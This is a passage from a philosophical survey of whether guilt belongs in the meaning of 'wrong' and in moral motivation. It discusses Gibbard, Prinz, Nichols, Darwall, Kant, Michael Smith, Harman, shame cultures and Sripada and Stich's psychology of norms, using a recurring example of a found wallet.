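Nye's main argument for including feelings in the definition of "wrong" is that people have thought very different things wrong, including hurting others, swearing, cloning animals and neglecting religious rituals. Many of them were mistaken, but they weren't misusing the word. So "wrong" can't simply mean "harmful" or "forbidden by God", and Nye finds it hard to identify anything these judgements share except the thought that guilt and anger would be fitting.

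Darwall imagines a woman who could do a great deal of good for strangers by putting her own life at serious risk. A strict utilitarian says that she must do it. A critic agrees that it would be morally best but says that it goes beyond her duty. The two understand each other and still disagree, so Darwall concludes that "wrong" can't mean "less than morally best". He thinks they disagree about whether she would deserve blame for refusing without an excuse.

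### What it is for guilt to make sense

The definition still contains the idea of a feeling that makes sense, which Gibbard explains with a theory he calls *norm-expressivism*. Gibbard thinks that someone who calls a feeling rational is expressing their acceptance of norms that permit it, rather than describing the feeling. So the finder isn't reporting a special kind of fact about the wallet.

Theories of this type have trouble with simple arguments, such as:

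1. Keeping the wallet is wrong.
2. If keeping the wallet is wrong, getting your brother to keep it is wrong.
3. So getting your brother to keep it is wrong.

The argument is valid. But someone can accept the second line without having anything against keeping the wallet, so "wrong" doesn't seem to express an attitude there. If it does express one in the first line, the word has changed its meaning, and the conclusion shouldn't follow.

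Gibbard answers that a moral judgement rules out combinations of norms and facts. The first line rules out every combination on which keeping the wallet isn't wrong. The second rules out combinations on which keeping it is wrong but getting your brother to keep it isn't. On every combination that remains, getting your brother to keep it is wrong, which is the argument's conclusion.

Sinnott-Armstrong (1993), in *Some Problems for Gibbard's Norm-Expressivism*, accepts that this works as far as it goes, but points out that a philosopher who believes in moral facts could use the same device. He thinks Gibbard's theory is distinctive because it both denies that moral judgements are true or false and claims that people who accept a norm are moved by it. The second claim causes problems later.

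### Putting the feeling in the judgement, or beside it

On Gibbard's account, someone can judge that guilt would make sense while feeling nothing. Jesse Prinz, in *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007), makes the feeling part of the judgement. He uses "sentiment" for a lasting disposition to have certain emotions. Someone with a sentiment against stealing tends to feel guilty or ashamed when she steals and angry when others do. For Prinz, believing that stealing is wrong consists in having that sentiment, and when she judges a particular theft wrong, her judgement normally contains one of those emotions.

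Prinz can allow that the finder might be too tired to feel anything tonight and still think it wrong to keep the wallet, because she would still be disposed to feel guilt or a similar emotion about it. On this view, a finder with no tendency to feel guilt, anger or anything similar about theft does not think it wrong, and if he says it is, he is reporting other people's morality. This is clearly a form of internalism, and it faces the usual difficulty that many people find a sincere amoralist easy to imagine.

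In *Sentimental Rules* (2004), Shaun Nichols thinks that ordinary judgements about harm depend on both a set of rules about what people may not do and a separate emotional response to suffering. The emotion isn't enough by itself, since an earthquake can upset people without their thinking that anybody did wrong. A rule without the emotion is more like a rule of etiquette. People treat a rule as more serious and less dependent on anyone's authority when it forbids something they already find upsetting.

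Nichols tested this with disgust, which has nothing to do with harm. He described a dinner guest who spits into his glass of water before drinking from it. People tended to say the spitting would be wrong even if the host allowed it, and those who were less easily disgusted were less likely to say so. The result suggests that emotion can give a rule extra authority, though it doesn't show that guilt in particular does.

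So Nichols would expect a finder who feels nothing to know that keeping wallets is forbidden, and perhaps to apply the rule quite accurately. But he would expect the finder to treat it much like any other rule and have little motivation to follow it.

Nichols also objects to Gibbard that children of three or four already distinguish hitting someone from breaking a school rule, but don't understand guilt until several years later. If they judge that hitting is wrong, they can't be judging that guilt would make sense. Gibbard could reply that small children have a simpler idea of wrongness, perhaps based on anger, which they understand much earlier. That is plausible, but Gibbard would then be conceding that a person can understand a good deal about right and wrong before understanding guilt.

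### Obligation as accountability

In Darwall's own theory, it is part of the idea of a wrong act that anyone, including the person who did it, could justifiably blame her for doing it without an excuse. Blame differs from contempt because it "comes with an RSVP", as Darwall puts it, meaning that the person who blames demands a response. If a man blames a woman for keeping his wallet, he is demanding that she admit what she did and hold herself to the standard she broke, whereas an aristocrat who looks down on a serf makes no such demand.

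In *Moral Psychology as Accountability*, Dill and Darwall use this theory to argue that people have a motive of conscience, a desire not to be *blameworthy*, as well as a desire not to be *blamed*. The finder who noticed the camera above the till had only the desire not to be blamed. Someone who feels no guilt could still see that blame would be justified, but Dill and Darwall think he could not fully hold himself accountable, because that requires feeling guilt as well as believing that one did wrong.

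Their opponents think that people want only to look moral. The best-known evidence comes from experiments in which Daniel Batson and his colleagues asked people to divide two tasks, one pleasant and one dull, between themselves and a stranger. The researchers said that flipping a coin would be fairest. About half the participants flipped one, and 90% of those gave themselves the pleasant task anyway. They also rated their own conduct as more moral than the non-flippers rated theirs.

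When the researchers sat people in front of a mirror, those who flipped the coin took the pleasant task only 50% of the time. Dill and Darwall conclude that the first group had fooled themselves, although their behaviour looks like hypocrisy. Flipping the coin had satisfied their consciences, whereas the people facing the mirror had to notice what they were doing and behaved fairly.

Dill and Darwall interpret research on "moral licensing" in the same way. In one study, people who had rejected sexist or racist statements on an anonymous questionnaire were afterwards more likely to make biased hiring choices. Because the questionnaire was anonymous, rejecting the statements couldn't have improved anyone's reputation and could only have made participants feel that they had already shown themselves to be decent. Attempts to reproduce licensing effects have since had mixed results, so these effects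 are weak evidence.

Dill and Darwall admit that both theories can explain most of what people do *before* acting. For example, people cooperate more when others express disapproval of freeloaders. They might do so because they fear disapproval, or because it reminds them that freeloading is wrong.

Dill and Darwall think that what people do after acting wrongly is better evidence of their motives. They would expect someone who cared only about approval to make excuses or hide, as people tend to do when ashamed, rather than try to repair the damage, as people tend to do when they feel guilty. They infer that guilt expresses a real motive of conscience, and that the same motive is present before people act.

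This is reasonable evidence that guilt and shame involve different motives. It is weaker evidence about conscience, because apologising is often good for one's reputation. Guilt also doesn't always lead to apology. The blog post *Is Guilt a Moral Emotion?* describes a hypothetical man who promised to check a friend's flat, didn't bother, and learns that a leak has ruined it. He feels bad, and starts complaining about the pipes and how unreasonable his friend is. The post suggests that guilt basically motivates people to get rid of the guilt, and that making amends is only one way to do that.

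### The problem of circularity

Many philosophers explain guilt in terms of wrongness, the reverse of Gibbard's approach. Ingram (2018), in *Deontic Moral Experience*, follows Gabriele Taylor in holding that the thought of having violated an obligation distinguishes guilt from shame and regret. This would explain why people can feel guilty about almost anything, including flipping a light switch on the Sabbath. But if it is true, then on Gibbard's account, to think an act wrong is to think that it would make sense to feel that one had done wrong, which doesn't explain "wrong" to anyone who doesn't already know what it means.

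Gibbard recognised the danger and replied that an emotion need not contain a judgement, since he can be angry with someone while thinking that they acted as they should. Greenspan held that guilt requires at least the thought of having done wrong, but Nye thinks that someone who breaks a friend's lamp despite taking every care might feel guilty without even a passing impression that they deserved reproach.

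Taylor describes a similar case but explains it differently. A man who has given up his childhood religion still feels guilty when he skips church. When he thinks about it calmly, he sees nothing wrong with staying at home, but Taylor thinks the feeling itself still contains the idea of a prohibition. This disagreement seems hard to settle, because Taylor and Nye would both expect the man to have the same feeling and describe it the same way.

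If guilt doesn't contain the thought of wrongdoing, Gibbard has to identify it in some other way. He proposes that people recognise guilt as a state that certain kinds of their own acts typically cause, that shows in a guilty manner, and that moves them to apologise and make amends. These acts are the central cases in which people in their culture think someone is at fault.

Sinnott-Armstrong has two objections to this proposal. First, moral vegetarians often say that they feel guilty after eating meat, though their culture doesn't treat eating meat as a central case of fault and they have nobody to apologise to. They seem to call the feeling guilt because they think they did wrong. Second, where Sinnott-Armstrong grew up, putting the fork on the right side of the plate was a standard example of a fault. Gibbard can exclude this example only if he already knows that it is a fault of manners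 and not of morals.

These objections seem to show that Gibbard can't define guilt without using some moral ideas. But his opponents have a similar problem. If guilt contains the thought that one did wrong, they need to say what that thought is without mentioning guilt. Nye doubts that they can, because people have thought so many different things wrong. Ingram answers that "ought" is a simple concept, which philosophers can explain but not define.

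Perhaps neither guilt nor wrongness is the more basic idea. If children learn to feel guilty and to use the word "wrong" together, as Greenspan suggests, it isn't surprising that adults can't fully explain one without the other. A circular account can still show how the two are connected, but it can't define wrongness in terms that a person with no moral ideas could understand.

### Survivors and dieters

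People also feel guilty when they don't think they have done anything wrong. Someone who survives a disaster may feel guilty towards those who died. Others feel guilty about eating ice cream while on a diet, or about spending their holiday savings on sweets.

These cases are a problem for the view that feeling guilty about an act is the same as judging it wrong. They are less of a problem for Gibbard, who asks whether guilt makes sense. A survivor who says "I know I did nothing wrong, but I can't stop feeling guilty" may mean that their guilt doesn't make sense. *Rationalizing Indirect Guilt* sets out the argument that such guilt is a mistake because the person acted without fault and seems to have nothing to put right.

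But guilt sometimes seems to make sense when nobody has done wrong. Sedgwick (2008), in *Sentimentalism and Moral Motivation*, discusses an example from the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson. Your mother is mentally ill and getting worse, and she has always dreaded being "put away". Caring for her at home is wearing out your family, and you doubt you can go on. You put her in a nursing home, convinced it is right, and you feel guilty. Many people would think less of you if you felt no guilt.

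Nye replies that they may be judging the person's character, since it might be a bad sign about her if she felt no guilt here, even if guilt didn't fit what she had done. He also suggests that the fitting feeling is *compunction*, a reluctance that resembles guilt but lacks the sense that one just can't do the thing. The distinction is fair, but it is convenient for his theory, and people in this situation usually say they feel guilty.

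Gibbard's second condition deals with the other cases more simply. Even if it makes sense for the dieter to feel guilty about the ice cream, it makes no sense for anyone else to be angry with her. The same is true of the survivor. As Mill might have put it, neither of them owes a debt that other people could exact. Someone who defines wrongness by guilt alone can't give this reply. It also doesn't settle the nursing-home case, because the mother may well be angry, and her anger might make sense.

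### From judging to being moved

Thinking that guilt would make sense is different from feeling guilty, just as thinking a joke is funny is different from laughing. This distinction helped Gibbard explain the survivor's case, but it raises the question of why thinking that guilt would make sense should move anyone.

Sinnott-Armstrong imagines believing that he is morally required to report his betting income to the tax authorities. He is sure that he won't get caught or feel guilty, and he has no motivation to report it. Gibbard defines accepting a norm as whatever state leads people both to avow it in discussion and to be guided by it. If being guided is essential, Sinnott-Armstrong doesn't accept the norm about taxes, which seems false. If it isn't, Gibbard's theory loses the link with motivation that made it distinctive.

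Sedgwick thinks the prospect of guilt provides the link. Guilt is unpleasant, so people who believe they would have good reason to feel it try to avoid acts that would bring it on. This may explain a lot of ordinary behaviour, but it doesn't help with the tax case, in which the person expects no guilt. On this account, people are deterred by the guilt they expect to feel, which can be less than the guilt they think they deserve.

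Nye makes the link more direct. Judging that a feeling is fitting tends to produce it, much as realising that a spider is harmless tends to reduce fear of it. So when the finder judges that she should feel obligated not to keep the wallet, she will tend to feel obligated, and that feeling includes some motivation. The tendency can fail, as it does in people who still fear spiders they know are harmless.

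Nye also argues that even someone who isn't moved has a reason to act:

1. If keeping the wallet is wrong, it is fitting to feel obligated not to keep it.
2. Feeling obligated not to keep it includes being motivated not to keep it.
3. So it is fitting to be motivated not to keep it.
4. If it is fitting to be motivated not to do something, there is a reason not to do it.

If this argument works, the amoralist who pockets the wallet has a reason to hand it in. But the argument doesn't motivate him to do so, and it doesn't show that he must feel motivated.

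In *Reply to Commentators*, Gibbard (2022) says he has sometimes held that people who fail to do what they think they must don't really believe they must, at least at that moment. Someone who stays in bed may be thinking "I must get up, but not quite yet." More recently he has retreated to the view that a person can believe he must do something and still not do it, but is then being inconsistent. He isn't sure the retreat was necessary. Someone who is convinced that he must do something but doesn't feel obligated is, he says, like a person who thinks that everyone will die some day but that he won't.

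Gibbard thinks the amoralist can use moral words and hold beliefs in which they appear, but misses their point. What the amoralist means by "wrong" depends on other people, who use the word to settle what to do and how to feel. This is close to Greenspan's view that morality can tolerate some unmoved speakers as long as most people are moved. Gibbard's view also implies that his analysis of "wrong" doesn't by itself explain why most people are moved. That depends on whether they tend to feel what they think it makes sense to feel.

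## The view that moral agents can do without guilt

Gibbard's analysis of "wrong" doesn't explain why people who think guilt would make sense are usually moved to act. Some philosophers and psychologists think that guilt plays little part in this motivation. Immanuel Kant and Michael Smith argue that reason can supply it. Gilbert Harman points to good people who never feel guilt, and Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich describe a mechanism that could make people follow learned norms as ends in themselves. These arguments don't depend on one another, so someone could reject Kant's argument and still accept Harman's.

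### Kant on respect

Kant denied Hume's claim that reason alone never moves anyone. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he imagines a man whose prince threatens to execute him unless he gives false evidence against an honest person. The man may not be sure he would refuse, but he will admit that he could. Kant thinks the man knows this because he knows he ought to refuse. Since refusing means overcoming his love of life, Kant concludes that awareness of duty can move people even against their strongest inclinations.

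Kant did give a role to one feeling, which he called respect for the moral law. He thought that most feelings come from the way things affect us, but that reason produces respect by itself. It happens roughly like this:

1. People want to be happy, and they tend to treat their own wishes as if these had authority over everyone. Kant calls this self-conceit.
2. Someone who recognises a duty sees that her wishes have no such authority. This humbles her, and it hurts.
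3. The law that humbles her comes from her own reason, and seeing this is elevating. Her self-conceit also no longer stands in the way of doing her duty.

The finder might notice herself thinking that she deserves the eighty pounds because she has had a bad week. When she realises that a bad week gives her no claim on a stranger's money, she feels small for having had the thought, and then rather better for being able to see that it was wrong.

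This respect differs from guilt because the finder can feel it when she has done nothing wrong, and she can feel it towards other people. Kant says that even when he holds his head high, his spirit bows before a humble man who is more upright than he is.

It is less clear whether Kant thought moral motivation needs a feeling. He describes the feeling of respect as morality itself considered as an incentive, rather than a separate incentive to be moral. Andrews Reath takes this to mean that recognising the moral law motivates us, and that the feeling is only how creatures with competing desires experience this recognition. Richard McCarty thinks the feeling provides some of the motivation, because it has to compete with other feelings. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant wrote that a person with no capacity for moral feeling would be morally dead.

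So Kant probably concedes that human beings need some feeling if duty is to move them. But Mill thought the feeling makes the duty binding, whereas Kant thought the finder is hurt because she has already recognised that the duty binds her. Kant also thought that a perfectly good being with no contrary desires would neither feel respect nor need it.

Some philosophers said that people avoid vice because it makes them uneasy. Kant replied that a wrongdoer whose conscience torments him must already care about duty, or his offence would not bother him, so the torment can't explain why he cares. This is a good objection to the view that adults become moral by noticing how bad guilt feels. It is weaker against Greenspan's view, because the childhood sadness and anger from which she thinks guilt develops don't require any concern for duty.

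Humeans have a more general objection to the idea that moral beliefs can move people on their own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that if beliefs were enough to motivate, people with the same beliefs should have the same motivation, and they don't seem to. Opponents of Hume usually answer that a person who isn't moved has failed to understand something. Followers of McDowell, for example, say that a belief is sure to motivate only if it is part of a full understanding of how to live. That may be true of some people, but the second finder, who pockets the wallet, doesn't seem to have misunderstood anything about the wallet or its owner.

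### Smith's practicality requirement

Smith also thinks that reason can do the work, but he doesn't need a special feeling like respect. His central claim, which he calls the practicality requirement, is that someone who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. It follows from his account of moral judgement, on which the finder believes something about what she would want if she were fully rational:

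1. The finder judges that it is right to hand in the wallet.
2. So she believes that, if she were fully rational, she would want herself to hand it in.
3. If she believes this and has no wish to hand it in, her attitudes don't fit together by her own standards.
4. Rational people tend to bring their attitudes into line.
5. So if she is rational, she will have some wish to hand it in.

Smith's argument doesn't appeal to guilt or any other discomfort. He treats the tendency to bring one's attitudes into line as part of being rational, rather than as a further desire that someone might lack.

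The argument describes how rational people behave, but not how many people are rational in this sense or how they manage it. Plenty of people believe they would go for a run if they were thinking clearly, yet stay on the sofa without feeling any conflict. Smith can call them irrational, but Greenspan could accept the whole argument and add that discomfort is what brings real people's wishes into line with their judgements. The practicality requirement makes guilt unnecessary for an ideally rational person, but leaves open whether the rest of us need it.

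### Changing one's mind, and the charge of fetishism

Smith's other argument starts from the way motivation follows judgement. In his example, a man intends to vote for a libertarian party, but a friend persuades him that his basic values are mistaken and that he ought to vote for the social democrats. If he is a good and strong-willed person, he will now want to vote for the social democrats and no longer want to vote for the libertarians.

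On Smith's view, the man's motivation changed because he is rational and has changed his judgement. Externalists have to add a desire that explains why his motivation changed to match his new judgement. Smith thinks the only candidate is a desire to do whatever is right.

Philosophers call this a desire *de dicto*, because the idea of rightness is part of what the person wants. Someone with a desire *de re* wants to do things that are in fact right, such as helping a friend, but their rightness isn't part of what the person wants. Smith thinks that good people want things like honesty, justice and their friends' happiness *de re*, and that having only the desire *de dicto* would be a fetish. He compares it with a case from Bernard Williams, in which a man who can save either his wife or a stranger from drowning first considers whether morality permits him to save his wife, which Williams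 thought was "one thought too many".

Externalists have replied that they can explain most changes of motivation without the fetish. Strandberg (2007), in *Externalism and the Content of Moral Motivation*, describes a woman who thinks it right not to give money to the beggars in her town, because she expects them to spend it on drugs. She then learns that they won't. She has always wanted to help people in need, and now that she sees giving as a way of helping, she wants to give. Her motivation has changed along with her judgement, even though the desire that moves her is *de re*.

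This doesn't yet cover Smith's voter, who changes his mind about which features make an act right. Strandberg answers that people who change their minds in this way have usually cared about the new feature before. Suppose the woman used to think that acts were right because they made people self-reliant, and now thinks they are right because they relieve need. She probably wanted to relieve need all along. Similarly, an egoist who comes to believe in altruism probably had some unselfish tendencies already. Strandberg admits that this won't be true of everybody.

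In the remaining cases, externalists do need the general desire to do what is right, but that desire is not obviously a vice. Hallvard Lillehammer imagines a father who discovers that his son is a murderer, judges that he ought to go to the police, and goes, against everything he feels for his son. If he goes only because it is right, most people would think better of him for it. Williams's husband seems cold because he needed to think it was morally permitted to do what love should have made him do, whereas the father has to act against his love.

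Svavarsdóttir replies that a wish to be moral can give rise to direct concern, which also fits ordinary experience. For example, a man who wants to be a decent person might become convinced that the suffering of pigs matters. He reads about how farmers keep them, and after a few months he cares about the pigs themselves. His desire to be decent explains why his motivation changed, though he may never think about being moral when he orders lunch.

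Smith's argument therefore seems to fail against externalism, but it is still useful for testing explanations of moral motivation by guilt. Dill and Darwall's motive of conscience is a *de dicto* desire not to be blameworthy. A person with no other moral motive would be as odd as Smith says, but a person who fell back on this one when she didn't care much about the wallet's owner would be fairly normal.

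### Harman's guiltless good person

Harman takes a more direct approach in "Guilt-Free Morality" (2009). He considers several ways in which philosophers and psychologists have tied guilt to morality, including these:

- Someone who knows that she has acted wrongly ought to feel guilty, and is unjustified if she doesn't.
- Only a person of bad character could know that she had acted wrongly and feel no guilt.
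- A person's moral principles are the ones she would feel guilty about violating, so someone who is incapable of guilt has no moral principles.

Harman rejects such links because he thinks that basically moral people may consistently act well without ever feeling serious guilt. According to *Rationalizing Indirect Guilt*, he describes himself as one of these people.

If the description is accurate, it strongly undermines the claim about principles. A man who keeps his promises even when doing so is against his interests, criticises people who break theirs, and would call it wrong if he broke one himself has a principle about promises. It would be strange to say that he lacks one because of how he would feel after breaking a promise. The description also weakens the claim about character, since his critics would have to find something bad in a man who behaves well and intends to.

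Harman's example of a good person who feels no guilt is weaker against the claim that wrongdoers ought to feel guilty. If a son arranges his mother's funeral perfectly and comforts everyone there but feels nothing, people may reasonably think he should have felt grief. Similarly, Harman's good person might do everything right after a lapse and still lack an appropriate feeling. The example is even weaker against Gibbard's analysis, because a good person who feels no guilt can agree that guilt would make sense.

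*Rationalizing Indirect Guilt* gives a reason to think that moral people who feel no guilt lose nothing. Guilt seems to contain a judgement, such as "I let her down", and a painful feeling. Someone who made the judgement without feeling the pain would have the same information. Guilt can also make people overcautious or preoccupied with themselves, and she would avoid this. The paper infers that if Harman is right about himself, guilt at most helps people to behave well. But it adds that explaining how we could live as well without guilt would take an ambitious revision of the West's inherited ethical ideas.

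### Replies to Harman

It is hard to know what Harman lacks. In 2010 he organised a workshop on guilt and shame with Corey Maley, and the workshop notice (Rutgers Center for Cognitive Science, 2010) uses a definition of guilt from the psychologist June Tangney and her colleagues that covers any negative feeling about one's own act or omission. A man who winces when he remembers that he forgot his sister's birthday feels guilt on this definition. If Harman winces too, he isn't free of guilt, and his example shows only that good people can do without the severe kind. The notice also cites Tangney's observation that most people don't distinguish guilt from shame when they have acted badly, which makes their reports of which one they feel less reliable.

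Another reply draws on Greenspan (1994), who argues in *Guilt and Virtue* that guilt makes room for imperfect virtue, which people can still achieve after serious moral lapses. Suppose a man lied to his wife for years about their savings and has stopped. His honesty from now on does not show how he regards those lies. If he feels guilty, his earlier conduct no longer reflects his present character, because he now sides with the standard he broke. Harman could answer that the man can show this by confessing, paying the money back and accepting her distrust. That seems sufficient for most practical purposes, though his wife would probably still want to know that the lying bothered him.

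Harman's example also leaves open how he came to be good. He may have felt guilt as a small boy and later stopped needing it. His workshop with Maley raised the question of whether parents should bring up children to be susceptible to guilt. If some adults can be good without it, parents need a further reason to encourage it, and they might have one if guilt is the most dependable way to teach children to care about other people. Herdt describes a generation, which came of age in the 1960s and 1970s, that tried to raise children with positive reinforcement instead of punishment and guilt. Even if all their children turned out well, it wouldn't follow that the children never felt guilty, since friends, teachers and grandparents could also have made them feel it.

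Greenspan's general internalism is compatible with there being a few guiltless adults, because those adults learned moral language from people who felt guilt and use it among such people. An entire society without guilt would be better evidence for Harman's view, and some writers have claimed that such societies exist.

### Cultures of shame and languages without "guilt"

The anthropologist Ruth Benedict made the idea famous in *The Chrysanthemum and the Sword* (1946), a study of Japan, which she had never visited. She contrasted "guilt cultures", in which people have an internal conviction of sin, with "shame cultures", in which they behave well because of what others will say. E. R. Dodds later described the society in Homer's poems as a shame culture.

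As Benedict describes them, people in a shame culture are like the finder who hands in the wallet because of the camera above the till. Williams argued in *Shame and Necessity* (1993) that this misrepresents shame. People can feel ashamed when alone, at the thought of how they would look to someone whose opinion they respect, and the Greeks could too. If the person they imagine shares their standards, their shame enforces those standards much as guilt would.

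Harcourt (2023), in *Shame, Guilt, and the "Morality System"*, goes further and doubts that what the Greeks felt was shame in the modern sense. The Greek word *aidos* overlaps with "shame", but the Greeks did not divide shame and guilt as English speakers do. Harcourt thinks that insisting on the division makes it easy to miss that an emotion that isn't clearly either one could regulate how people behave. If that is right, the question of whether the Greeks had guilt may have no clear answer, much as it is unclear whether a language with one word for blue and green has a word for blue.

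Claims about vocabulary have a similar problem. Robert Levy reported in *Tahitians* (1973) that Tahitian had no word for a sense of guilt, though Tahitians talked about shame a great deal. That shows they paid more attention to shame than to guilt, but people can have feelings they have no word for. Seger Breugelmans and Ype Poortinga (2006) tested this with the Rarámuri, an indigenous people of northern Mexico who use the same word for shame and guilt. They asked participants what people would think, feel and want to do in situations that elsewhere provoke either shame or guilt. The participants distinguished the two kinds of situation in most of the ways people with separate words do.

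*Rationalizing Indirect Guilt* notes that psychologists don't generally count guilt among the primary emotions they expect to find everywhere, but also says that most people seem to have a propensity for it. The cross-cultural evidence fits both claims. It suggests that societies differ in how much they rely on guilt, but doesn't establish that any society does without it.

It also doesn't support the idea that morality could do without *painful* feelings. Shame hurts at least as much as guilt, and Greenspan has always allowed that different societies might use different mixtures of emotion. A society that relied on shame would be a problem for philosophers who make guilt specifically part of the meaning of "wrong". These philosophers would have to say that its members had no concept of wrongness, or that their word for shame also covered guilt.

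### Following a norm for its own sake

Sripada and Stich (2012), in *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, offer an account of what moves people that doesn't start from feeling. A norm, in their sense, is a rule about what people must, may or must not do that holds whether or not any law or institution backs it. They propose two innate mechanisms:

- An *acquisition mechanism* notices signs that a norm exists in the local community, works out what it requires, and passes this on.
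- An *implementation mechanism* stores the norm, detects violations of it, and produces motivation to comply with it and to punish people who break it.

The mechanisms are innate and the norms are learned, which would explain why every known society has norms but their content varies so much. Both mechanisms work automatically. If Sripada and Stich are right, the finder picked up a norm about other people's property as a child, and seeing the wallet triggers it, so she is inclined to hand the wallet in without first having to imagine feeling guilty.

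The crucial part of the model is that people who have acquired a norm treat complying with it as an *ultimate end*, something they want for its own sake. Kelly's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* contrasts this with a driver who loves speed and stays under 55 miles an hour only to avoid a ticket. She speeds up on a stretch of road where she knows there are no police. Someone who had internalised the speed limit would feel some reluctance to break it there too, though she might still do so. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) points out, a diner can feel the pull of the norm to leave a 20% tip and still decide to keep the money.

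Sripada and Stich take some of their evidence from everyday life. The economist Robert Frank had listed things people do with no prospect of reward, such as tipping at a roadside restaurant they will never visit again and returning a lost wallet full of cash. But it is easy to invent a selfish motive for any of these, so Sripada and Stich rely more on laboratory games.

In one of them, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter put 240 people into groups of four and gave each person 20 units of money. Each unit a player invested in a group project returned 0.4 units to every member, so the investor lost 0.6. If everybody invested everything, they each ended up with 32 units, but a player who kept all 20 while the others invested fully got 44. The players were anonymous and changed groups after every round, so nobody could build a reputation for generosity. They still invested far more than purely selfish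 players would have.

In another version, players could punish somebody else by paying one unit to take three away from them. They gained nothing from this, because they were about to move to a new group. Even so, 84.3% punished someone at least once in six rounds, and 34.3% did so five times or more.

These results count against the theory that people follow norms only for the sake of their reputations or future rewards, but not against guilt as a motive. Anonymity stops other people from finding out what a player did, but the player still knows. Someone who invests 20 units because she would feel bad about keeping them will behave like someone who treats fairness as an end in itself. Sripada and Stich think there is good evidence that anger drives punishment. They say it is tempting to suppose that emotion drives compliance too, but they have found no very persuasive evidence that it does,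 though their own evidence doesn't rule it out.

### Does the motive have to be unpleasant?

Treating something as an end in itself is compatible with feeling bad about it. The father who gets up when his daughter coughs is worried, but he wants her to be well for her own sake. So the norm model could be true even if discomfort supplies all the force. Researchers who accept something like the model disagree about this, and Kelly distinguishes four views of where the force comes from:

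- *Basic emotions.* Each norm borrows the force of an emotion such as anger, disgust or shame. Complying would often involve something unpleasant.
- *Several building blocks.* Norms can also draw on desires, preferences, or the tendency to imitate. Young children copy adults spontaneously, often including steps that serve no purpose, and there is no reason to think that this hurts.
- *Basic affect.* The brain constructs both emotions and normative motivation from simpler pleasant and unpleasant feelings.
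- *A basic normative motive.* People have a distinctive motive to follow norms, and it doesn't borrow its force from anything else.

Kelly doesn't choose between them. He thinks nobody has yet made a convincing case for a basic normative motive or ruled one out.

Differing definitions of an internalised norm can hide the disagreement. Kelly quotes the economist Herbert Gintis, who describes internalised norms as those enforced partly by shame, guilt and loss of self-esteem. Other researchers say that a norm is internalised when following it becomes an end in itself. By Gintis's definition, a norm that someone followed gladly and without any threat of guilt would hardly count as internalised, yet Harman says he has norms of this kind.

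Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021) make the most detailed argument that the motive is unpleasant, in *The sense of should*. They think people learn to feel anxious about violating other people's expectations. If you do something that nobody expects, you can no longer easily predict how people will react, and the brain uses more energy when its environment is unpredictable. Conforming keeps other people predictable. This would explain why someone suppresses a cough in a quiet corridor or waits until the end of a lecture to go to the toilet, even when no one would punish them for doing otherwise.

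But Theriault and colleagues distinguish this feeling from moral obligation, which they define as motivation by a personal value that can go against what others expect. Someone who tells a painful truth that nobody wants to hear has to overcome the sense of should. Their model may therefore explain much of the finder's unease about what the staff would think, but less of what moves her if she believes that everyone in the café would keep the money.

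Some evidence suggests that people comply with norms by default. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research suggesting that people may need self-control to *break* a norm they have internalised, such as the norm against breaking promises. If so, the finder may hand in the wallet much as she stops at a red light, without being goaded. She might feel uneasy only if she considered keeping it. This would reconcile Greenspan's account with the norm model, since discomfort would matter mainly when people are tempted, but the research doesn't show that discomfort works this way.

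### Norms that lag behind judgements

The norm model also creates a problem for Smith, who thinks that when good and strong-willed people change their judgement, their motivation reliably changes too. Sripada and Stich suspect that people keep "two sets of books", one for the norms that move them and one for the moral principles they would defend. Reasoning can change the principles without changing the norms. A man might sincerely conclude that he owes as much to strangers abroad as to his neighbours, and still feel guilty only about his neighbours.

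Sripada and Stich admit they have little evidence for this idea. It does fit some cases that trouble other theories, such as Taylor's man who no longer believes he should go to church but still feels guilty when he doesn't. Smith could say that these people aren't fully rational. But if most people keep two sets of books, the reliable connection he describes between judgement and motivation holds for fewer people than he suggests.

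The norms people acquire may also have nothing to do with morality as we usually think of it. Sripada and Stich expect the mechanism to store rules about food, funerals and deference to superiors alongside rules about killing and stealing, and to make people follow all of them. Huckleberry Finn would have acquired the norm about reporting runaway slaves in the same way as his better norms. Like Mill's internal sanction, the mechanism could explain why people feel bound to do something without showing that they have a good reason to do it.

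### Concern and pride

Some motives for doing right involve no norm. The finder might hand in the wallet because she wants its owner to get his money back, without feeling bad or judging that keeping it would be wrong. If good people mostly act like this, as Smith thinks, moral judgement might matter less to good conduct than philosophers tend to assume.

But concern has limits. People feel it most for those they like or can picture, and some duties don't help anyone in particular. If the wallet had belonged to a bank, or to somebody the finder disliked, she might have felt very little concern. Kant describes a philanthropist who has always enjoyed helping others, until his own troubles leave him with no sympathy to spare. If he still helps, a theory that relies only on concern can't explain why, but one that relies on guilt, respect or an internalised norm could.

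Pride might partly replace guilt as a motive, and it is pleasant. Theriault and colleagues quote Adam Smith, the eighteenth-century economist and moral philosopher, who thought that nature had given people a desire for approval and also a desire to be "what ought to be approved of". The second desire could move the finder of a lost wallet to hand it in. She likes being honest, and returning the wallet lets her go on thinking of herself that way. Hume thought that an honest person's satisfaction in reviewing her own conduct was worth more than anything a clever cheat could gain.

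However, pride doesn't fit obligation very well. Dill and Darwall distinguish what merits pride or praise from what is morally obligatory. The finder could be proud of adding twenty pounds of her own, which was never her duty. But if she told her friends how proud she was of not stealing, they might wonder whether she usually steals. Pride in her character can still discourage theft, because stealing would spoil it. But then she is held back by the unpleasant thought of losing her good opinion of herself, and the supposedly pleasant motive looks a lot like anticipatory shame. Experiments that compare pride with guilt can show which changes behaviour more, though they may have trouble separating the two.

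### What would tell the accounts apart

Almost everyone in these debates expects an ordinary person who finds a wallet to judge that keeping it is wrong, feel a little uneasy, and hand it in. They disagree about what would happen if the unease were missing, so watching ordinary people won't do much to settle the disagreement.

Mill would expect that only external sanctions could restrain a person who had never felt the pain of conscience. Prinz would expect someone with no tendency towards guilt, anger or similar emotions to see nothing wrong with stealing. Harman would expect some people without guilt to behave as well as anyone else. These predictions are hard to test, because people who lack guilt may also lack empathy, fear or an interest in other people. Philosophers have therefore paid much attention to psychopathy and autism, which seem to involve different combinations of deficits.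 A convincing example of Harman's good person would have to return a lost wallet they could have kept undetected, explain why keeping it would have been wrong without merely citing a rule, and be free of shame and anxiety as well as guilt.

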